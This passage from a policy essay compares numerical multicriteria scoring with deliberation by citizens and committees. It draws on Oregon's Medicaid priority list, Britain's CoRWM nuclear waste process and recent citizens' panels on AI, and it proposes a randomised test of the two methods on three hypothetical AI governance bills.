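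Al Gore, then a senator, accused Oregon of rationing health care to its poorest women and children. He objected more to the question the planners were asking than to their answer. They had once expected their list to set a minimum level of care for everyone in the state, but it ended up applying only to people on public insurance.

The plan began in 1994 and added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid within three years. Administrators estimated that the list itself saved only about 2 per cent of spending over the first five years. Perry and Hotze mention critics who credited the expansion to a cigarette tax and managed care, in which the state pays health plans a fixed amount per patient.

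### What a total can hide

The health policy scholars DiStefano and Krubiner think health agencies should be very wary of scoring. They were responding to the review by Baltussen and colleagues, who accept quantitative MCDA as long as a committee discusses the results. DiStefano and Krubiner agree about the discussion but argue that adding up scores works against two of the things MCDA is supposed to improve, the quality and transparency of decisions. A total can hide trade-offs within and between criteria, and people without technical training can't easily follow how the analyst arrived at it. DiStefano and Krubiner would have committees rely mainly on deliberation, with aids to help them consider what else the money could buy.

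Their point about trade-offs within a criterion also applies to the AI bills. Bill C scores 5 for openness. It might get that score by publishing its audits and holding its board meetings in secret, or by opening the meetings and keeping the audits secret, and a journalist might care very much which. A reader who sees only C's total of 0.52 can't even tell that it scored 5 for openness.

The usual reply is that judgement without numbers hides more. *Does technique matter*, a pilot study of weighting techniques, notes that critics regularly fault regulators' decisions as hard to repeat, of doubtful validity and not transparent. *Potential Criteria for Frameworks to Support the Evaluation of Innovative Medicines* says that people affected by a decision may resent it when they can't tell which values went into it. These complaints about existing practice don't show that scoring does better,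 but the committees DiStefano and Krubiner prefer would have to answer them.

Oregon's experience partly supports each side. Its formula concealed a moral judgement about small benefits and large ones, and few people without training would have spotted it in the equation. But the formula also produced a list that anyone could read, and absurd results, such as the ranking of thumb-sucking, exposed the judgement almost at once. If the commissioners had talked it over in private, nobody could have pointed to those results. The list that followed was arguably worse than either the formula or a private discussion, because it looked like the output of a method when much of the order came from adjustments by hand.

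### Safeguards

Some safeguards exist, but there is little evidence that they work. One is to have different people supply the scores and the weights. The Department of Energy did this for its nuclear waste sites, but Nutt's drug panel did not. Oregon took its facts from clinicians and its values from the public, though two-thirds of the people at its community forums worked in health care and only 5 per cent were on Medicaid. This separation did not fix the problems with Oregon's formula or stop the Department of Energy from choosing the site that ranked last.

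Rules about publicity and independence seem to have done some good. Oregon's *ORS 414.690* requires public meetings and forbids other state agencies to alter the list. John Bussman, the programme's medical director, said that when legislators phoned asking for exceptions for patients in their districts, he told them neither he nor the governor could make one. The commission did respond to public complaints, for instance by covering symptomless hernias in patients up to age 18. Bussman was describing his own programme, but these are at least specific cases.

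In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney advises settling the objectives before looking at the options. People who start from the options tend to notice only the objectives on which those options differ, and they miss better options that nobody has proposed. For AI policy, this would mean agreeing on the criteria and scales before any company publishes its plan, but most companies have already published theirs. Oregon's experience suggests that settling objectives first isn't enough. The state wrote down its policy objectives before it passed the law, but the commissioners found out what their formula had left out only when they saw the results. Testing the formula first on a dozen treatments whose order was obvious would have taken little effort.

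The commission eventually adopted a formula it found acceptable, which has been in use since 2008. The formula gives each of nine categories a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for care that makes little difference. It multiplies this weight by a score for the condition's impact, by the treatment's effectiveness, and by the share of their time with the condition that patients need medical services. Treatment for schizophrenia scores 3,600 and treatment for a mild sprain scores 2. Because the formula multiplies these factors, a treatment that doesn't work scores zero, which the South Korean weights for cancer drugs did not ensure.

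According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), commissioners had to move fewer than 5 per cent of the lines by hand, compared with over 70 per cent under the previous method. This is the state's own count. The commission also designed the formula, so it may have tuned the weights until they gave the order it wanted. DiPrete and Coffman expected the services that Medicaid didn't cover to stay virtually the same. The new formula may therefore have recorded the commissioners' judgement more than improved it, but critics can at least see and dispute the category weights.

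Oregon may not be able to use the list in its current form much longer. Hathi and Sandoe (2026), in *The Prioritized List of Health Services and the Benefit Update Project (BUP)*, told legislators in February that the state's federal permission to do so would end by January 1, 2027.

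## Does deliberation choose better than scoring?

Oregon's commissioners trusted their own judgement more than their first formula, which ranked tooth caps above emergency surgery, an order few people would defend. But one bad formula doesn't show that deliberation usually leads to better choices than scoring. To find out, we need cases where both methods were applied to the same question, and some standard for what counts as "better".

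Nobody can check the choice between the licensing agency (L), the certification scheme (C) and the disclosure law (D) against a right answer, so the next best thing is to look at how people made the choice and what happened afterwards. It matters whether those people resembled the public, understood the options and would choose the same way a month later. It also matters whether the losing side accepts the result, whether a government acts on it, how easily a company could have manipulated it, and whether it arrives before the question has changed.

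These tests conflict. A survey of a thousand voters represents the public better than an assembly of forty, but the assembly's members will know more by the end. A committee that spends three years on a question may give a well-informed answer too late to be useful. So anyone who claims that deliberation does better has to say by which test.

### Britain's nuclear waste, scored and discussed

Britain tried both deliberation and scoring on its nuclear waste. Several attempts to find a site for the waste had collapsed amid protest. In 1997, after a public inquiry, the government turned down a plan by Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste body, for an underground laboratory at Sellafield, in Cumbria. In 2003 the government appointed a Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to start again. *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), the committee's final report, describes the work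 in detail.

The committee began with fifteen options, including firing the waste into space and letting it melt down into an ice sheet. According to CoRWM's *Why Geological Disposal?* (2018), it kept only those that could be carried out in the reasonably foreseeable future. That left four broad options: interim storage, shallow burial of short-lived waste, deep geological disposal, and "phased" disposal, in which the underground repository stays open for a few hundred years before being sealed. Counting variants, the committee had fourteen options to score.

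Nearly 200 experts advised on the shortlist, as Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time. Specialists scored each option on 27 sub-criteria, grouped under 11 headings such as security, worker safety and the burden on future generations. Fewer environmental campaigners took part than CoRWM had hoped, particularly in the safety workshop, and the committee admitted that this may have increased agreement among the specialists.

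The public's main job was to say what mattered. Four citizens' panels, each with 12 to 16 members, met three times and spent most of a day questioning specialists. Another 568 groups, including churches and women's institutes, worked through a discussion guide, and more than 1,300 pupils took part through their schools.

The committee's members then set swing weights in public, guided by Lawrence Phillips, who later co-wrote the British study of drug harms. Security and short-term public safety got 23.3 per cent each, and flexibility and the burden on future generations got 16 per cent each. The other five headings shared the remaining 21.4 per cent.

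The committee itself translated the public's values into these weights. The groups that used the discussion guide had ranked the environment first, but the committee gave it only 7.1 per cent. This was defensible, because the public had mostly judged how important each criterion was in general, not how much the difference between the worst and best options on it mattered.

The committee gave no weight to two headings, cost and public safety after the first 300 years. It handled cost separately because the estimates were so uncertain. It left out later safety because nobody could assume that people would still be looking after a store by then, and the model could compare the options only over a period when all of them would be working. So the scoring omitted long-term safety, which many people would consider the main question about burying radioactive waste.

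Within those limits, every form of geological disposal beat every form of storage for high-level waste, the most dangerous kind, and phased disposal narrowly came first. Halving the weight on future generations didn't put storage ahead. Storage would have won only if flexibility had received about 35 per cent of the total weight instead of 16. In the hardest test, the committee took the weights and scores it associated with campaign groups and combined those least favourable to disposal. Ordinary geological disposal still came first, but underground stores near the existing sites were extremely close behind.

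### Where the two methods disagreed

The committee also made what it called a holistic assessment. Members discussed the options as wholes, showed which ones they provisionally preferred for each type of waste, and questioned one another about their reasons. Then they compared the results with the scoring:

| Waste | Scoring | Members' overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| High-level waste | Phased disposal first, ordinary geological disposal close behind | Large majority for some form of geological disposal |
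| Spent fuel and plutonium | Almost the same order, with deep boreholes third | Large majority for geological disposal, but some for boreholes |
| Intermediate-level waste | Geological disposal first, phased second | Large majority for some form of geological disposal |
| Uranium | Disposal only narrowly ahead of storage | Less than half for disposal |
| Waste from dismantled reactors | Shallow and geological disposal nearly level | Just under half for shallow disposal at or near existing sites |

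The agreement on most waste is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people set the weights and made the overall judgement. They did the scoring first, in Brighton, and had seen geological disposal win repeatedly before they discussed the options in Edinburgh. A member who found the scoring persuasive would naturally have favoured it in the discussion too.

The disagreements are more informative because members could usually trace them to a cause. Some liked boreholes for plutonium because the material would be very hard to steal from one. Boreholes had scored poorly mainly because the technology was still developing, which might change. For reactor waste, the specialists had assumed that coastal erosion could reach a shallow site, while members had assumed that the site would be out of its reach.

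The committee had the most trouble with phased disposal. It had ranked first for high-level waste because the specialists thought an open repository would give later generations more flexibility. Most committee members doubted that anyone would ever take the waste out again, in which case leaving the repository open for centuries would burden those generations for very little benefit. Yet most citizens' panel members, discussion groups and pupils had preferred it. Discussion had exposed a doubtful score that wasn't visible in the total, but even after asking the public again, the committee couldn't agree on whether to recommend early closure.

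The discussion also produced a package that was not on the shortlist. It combined geological disposal with secure interim storage, further research, and a rule that communities would have to volunteer and could withdraw up to a certain point. A weighted sum can rank such a package only after somebody has thought of it.

In April 2006 the whole committee endorsed the draft, although one member recorded a fundamental concern that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated the long-term safety of disposal. Most citizens and interested groups also supported it. Environmental groups liked many of its elements but mostly opposed burying the waste, and Greenpeace (2006) complained that the draft made disposal sound more urgent than safe packaging and storage. *Nuclear risk management on stage* (2009), a retrospective by decision analysts who had worked on the scoring, calls the recommendations "remarkably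 well-received". Although these analysts were hardly neutral, the reception did contrast with the earlier protests.

### Twenty years without a site

Geological disposal is still government policy, but Britain has no site for it. In late November, Cooper's *What next for UK’s nuclear waste disposal plans?* (2026) reported that only parts of west Cumbria were still under consideration. Nuclear-news' *Special investigation* (2026) reports that officials abandoned three other areas after local opposition. One was in Lincolnshire, where the community partnership closed in June 2025, according to *Regulatory scrutiny and engagement for geological disposal*.

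The body in charge of the search sent ministers its recommendation for the next stage in May. By late November, ministers had neither published it nor made a decision. A councillor whose ward includes Sellafield told Cooper he was frightened that people there would get frustrated and walk away. World Nuclear News' *UK parliament committee calls for speedier Sellafield clean-up* reports that the opening date has slipped from 2040 to the late 2050s. The facility may cost between £20 billion and £53 billion.

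If "better" means "acted upon", this case reflects poorly on deliberation. A critic could blame the voluntary principle, since communities that can withdraw often do. But in the United States, Congress imposed Yucca Mountain on Nevada after a study that relied far more on scoring, and that site has never received any waste for disposal either.

The committee had also warned that implementation would take several decades, perhaps one or two generations if communities objected, so it wanted robust storage in the meantime. The long search therefore doesn't show that the committee chose the wrong option, but it does show that people can widely agree on a general policy and still strongly object to carrying it out in a particular place. A national assembly might similarly endorse L without settling who would staff the agency or which developer would have to wait first.

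### Citizens and specialists on the kidney shortage

CoRWM had learned from an earlier trial of *deliberative mapping* that people with no technical background could handle the subject. Jacquelin Burgess, Andy Stirling and colleagues developed this method, which combines citizens' panels with the interviews used in multicriteria mapping. They tried it on Britain's shortage of kidneys for transplant. Four groups of citizens appraised ways to address the shortage, including transplants from animals. Specialists also appraised options and met the citizens face to face.

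The meeting is the important step because both sides have to explain their scores, which makes it easier to separate factual disputes from moral ones. A citizen who gives animal transplants a low score may be worried about infection, which a specialist can discuss with evidence, or may object to using animals in this way, which a specialist has no special authority to answer. The specialist may discover that she scored an operation without considering what it is like for the family of a living donor.

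Deliberative mapping doesn't show whether discussion chooses better than scoring, however. The citizens discussed the options in groups and also judged them against criteria, while the specialists had different knowledge and followed a different procedure. If the specialists and citizens rank the options differently, either difference could be the cause. Combining scoring and discussion in one process may well be wise, but it makes them hard to compare.

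### What citizens' panels on AI have done

Citizens' panels on AI usually borrow their design from panels on other subjects. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, then select members by lottery from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the panel resembles the public in traits such as age and sex. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that these panels vary widely in size and duration, and that the smallest often have about 15 members and meet for a day or two.

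Several have considered AI since 2024:

| Place and date | Who took part | Subject or result |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | A panel drawn by lot, over three weekends | AI as a challenge for the European Union |
| Ireland, September to December 2024 | A jury of 24 | AI in health care; asked for strong legislation and regulation |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | An assembly of 40, alongside a survey of 734 residents | 20 proposals on AI |
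| Edinburgh, spring 2026 | 99 invited stakeholders, for one day | Skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight |

The Belgian Federal Government organised the first panel during its EU presidency, with an oversight committee, and measured members' attitudes to AI and democracy before and after. Patient groups, researchers and industry ran the Irish jury through a joint platform, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The jury asked for regulation but also called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland", so its members hadn't simply become frightened of the technology.

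EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the Swiss assembly. The centre's summary, *AI, good servant, bad master*, says that people used AI heavily while worrying about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. The Edinburgh event differed because it brought together stakeholders, who have a professional or personal interest in the subject and can't stand in for the public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that one conclusion of the event was the need for a proper citizens' assembly.

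These bodies considered broad subjects and wrote their own recommendations. That is useful for finding out what people care about, but a panel that asks for "strong regulation" hasn't chosen between L, C and D, since supporters of all three could claim its backing.

Their effect on policy is hard to see so far. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly was one of 85 recommendations in the first interim report of a parliamentary committee on AI (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The committee repeated the recommendation in its second report in June 2026, when its vice-chair was still urging the government to set up the assembly (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

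### Does talking change anything?

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, come closer to an experiment. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question opposing experts, and then repeat the survey. *DeliberationBench* (2026) recounts that Fishkin and colleagues have often found large shifts in average opinion and gains in knowledge. Much of this evidence comes from people who promote the method, but critics can at least check the before-and-after surveys.

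If participants change their views during a deliberative poll, discussion may not be the cause, because they also read study material and hear presentations. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0 per cent wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3 per cent after the presentations and study material, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session of discussion. The small rise came before the three-day session, though the discussion may still have helped undecided people make up their minds or moved equal numbers in opposite directions.

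The figures come from *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which tests whether language models could stand in for such a panel. The researchers built simulated citizens from the records of real respondents and had them debate in 83 groups of six. Initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29 to 70 per cent across the four sets of simulated citizens. After three rounds of debate, a majority in all four sets favoured stopping, while a clear majority of the real panel favoured resuming. Debate was also not consistently better than having each simulated citizen think alone.

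So a legislator shouldn't replace an assembly with a simulation of one, even to save time. Using AI to help real people talk is more promising. In *Integrating artificial intelligence into citizens’ assemblies*, McKinney maps eleven possible uses over the life of an assembly. For example, an AI system could explain a technical term or help someone navigate a dense briefing.

Early results were mostly about how people felt. *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes a 2023 trial in which groups of 75 brainstormed for half an hour both in an ordinary chat room and in a system that used language models to connect their conversations. More than 80 per cent felt "more heard" with the AI system, and participants thought it produced better answers. These reactions are useful if the aim is acceptance, but they don't show that the answers were better. The models used in the trial are also long out of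 date.

### Briefings, loud voices and small numbers

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result without breaking any rules. A briefing on the three AI bills might open with a catastrophe or with a patient waiting for a drug, and either version could be accurate. Organisers try to prevent this influence with oversight committees and opposing experts, and CoRWM gave each citizens' panel four or five specialists with different views. These precautions are sensible, but organisers can't tell from a single panel whether they worked, because nobody sees what the same people would have decided after reading a different briefing. Scoring has the same weakness, since the wording and order of the questions affect the weights.

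Discussion can also push groups towards more extreme positions, especially when members already lean the same way and keep hearing arguments for their own side. Psychologists call this *group polarisation*. A random sample that hears from both sides should be less vulnerable. Fishkin and colleagues have found that views on complex policy questions can move closer together during deliberation, though *DeliberationBench* adds that this applies less to issues that are mainly about identity. The details of AI licensing are probably a complex policy question of this kind, but whether to stop building superintelligence may be becoming an identity issue.

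Confident speakers are harder to deal with. CoRWM's final package grew partly out of a "rough strategy" that one member brought to a private meeting. The others debated it clause by clause in public and changed it, so that member didn't dictate the result. Still, whoever writes the first draft has an advantage that isn't reflected in the model's weights, and the committee might have chosen a different package if somebody else had written it. Good moderators and secret ballots can limit such influence, but they can't remove it without also removing the persuasion that deliberation is for.

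Small assemblies also give only a rough estimate of public opinion. Suppose an assembly of 40 votes by 24 to 16 for L over D. Even if its members were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, so informed public support for L could be anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent. With 734 people, the margin would be under 4 points. In practice, people who accept an invitation also differ from those who decline, and the margin of error doesn't account for that. CoRWM's advisers told it that its panels could show the range of public views but weren't statistically representative. Showing that range seems the right use for a small panel, and these limits are a reason not to treat a narrow vote as a mandate.

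CoRWM's citizens' panels cared more about flexibility and the burden on future generations than its pupils and discussion groups did. CoRWM suggested that the pupils and discussion groups might have had too little time to consider these issues. That could be right, but the panels' members were also recruited differently and had read different material, so the comparison can't separate the effect of longer discussion from the effects of these other differences.

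Governments can ignore a weighted sum, as the choice of Hanford showed, and they can ignore a panel just as easily. But some panels have mattered a great deal. The South Korean government accepted the majority's view and resumed construction, and Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion preceded referendums that changed the constitution. In each case, the question was fairly definite and the government had to answer it, whereas a government can much more easily welcome a list of 20 proposals without acting on it.

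Speed matters more for AI than for radioactive waste that will be dangerous for thousands of years. CoRWM took 32 months to report. An AI committee that took as long and reported this December would have started in April 2024. One of the first proposals it considered might have been California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that September, more than two years before the committee reported. But CoRWM spent much of its time on a huge programme of consultation and scoring, and a panel doesn't need that much. The Belgian panel met over three weekends, and the Irish jury finished in four months. Either process could finish while a bill was still being considered, if it started well before the final vote.

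### A fair test

Asking one jury to score the AI bills and then discuss them would be cheap, but it would repeat CoRWM's problem, because the scores would influence the discussion. It would be better to randomly assign people to separate groups and give every group the same three bills, performance matrix and experts.

A study could, for example, divide 36 groups of 20 people into three sets of 12. In the first set, members would answer questions about swing weights on their own, and an analyst would calculate each group's choice. Groups in the second set would discuss the matrix and vote. Those in the third would read, listen and vote without discussion. The South Korean figures show why this third set is needed. If its members make the same choices as people who talk, discussion hasn't changed the choice, though it may have made people happier with it.

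Each group would count as one result, since people in the same room influence one another. If 11 of the 12 discussion groups chose C while the scoring groups split evenly among the three bills, discussion would be the more repeatable method. If the discussion groups split instead, the outcome of any single assembly would depend heavily on who was in it.

A method can give consistent results and still be wrong, so the researchers should also plant some faults in the materials. Half the groups in each set could get a matrix that lists openness twice under different names, or a briefing written by a supporter of L. A careful group might notice the duplicate and discount it, while people weighting criteria alone might miss it. But a persuasive member might also make a group's errors worse. The researchers could return after a month to see who had changed their mind. They could also describe each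 procedure to people who disliked its result and ask whether they would accept it.

Nobody appears to have run a test like this on AI governance proposals. The nearest example from another field is CoRWM's work, which compared two judgements by one committee. The full test would need 720 people, eighteen times as many as the Swiss assembly, but the groups could meet at the same time. A smaller first attempt could leave out the planted faults and test only whether twelve groups, given the same three bills, choose the same one.
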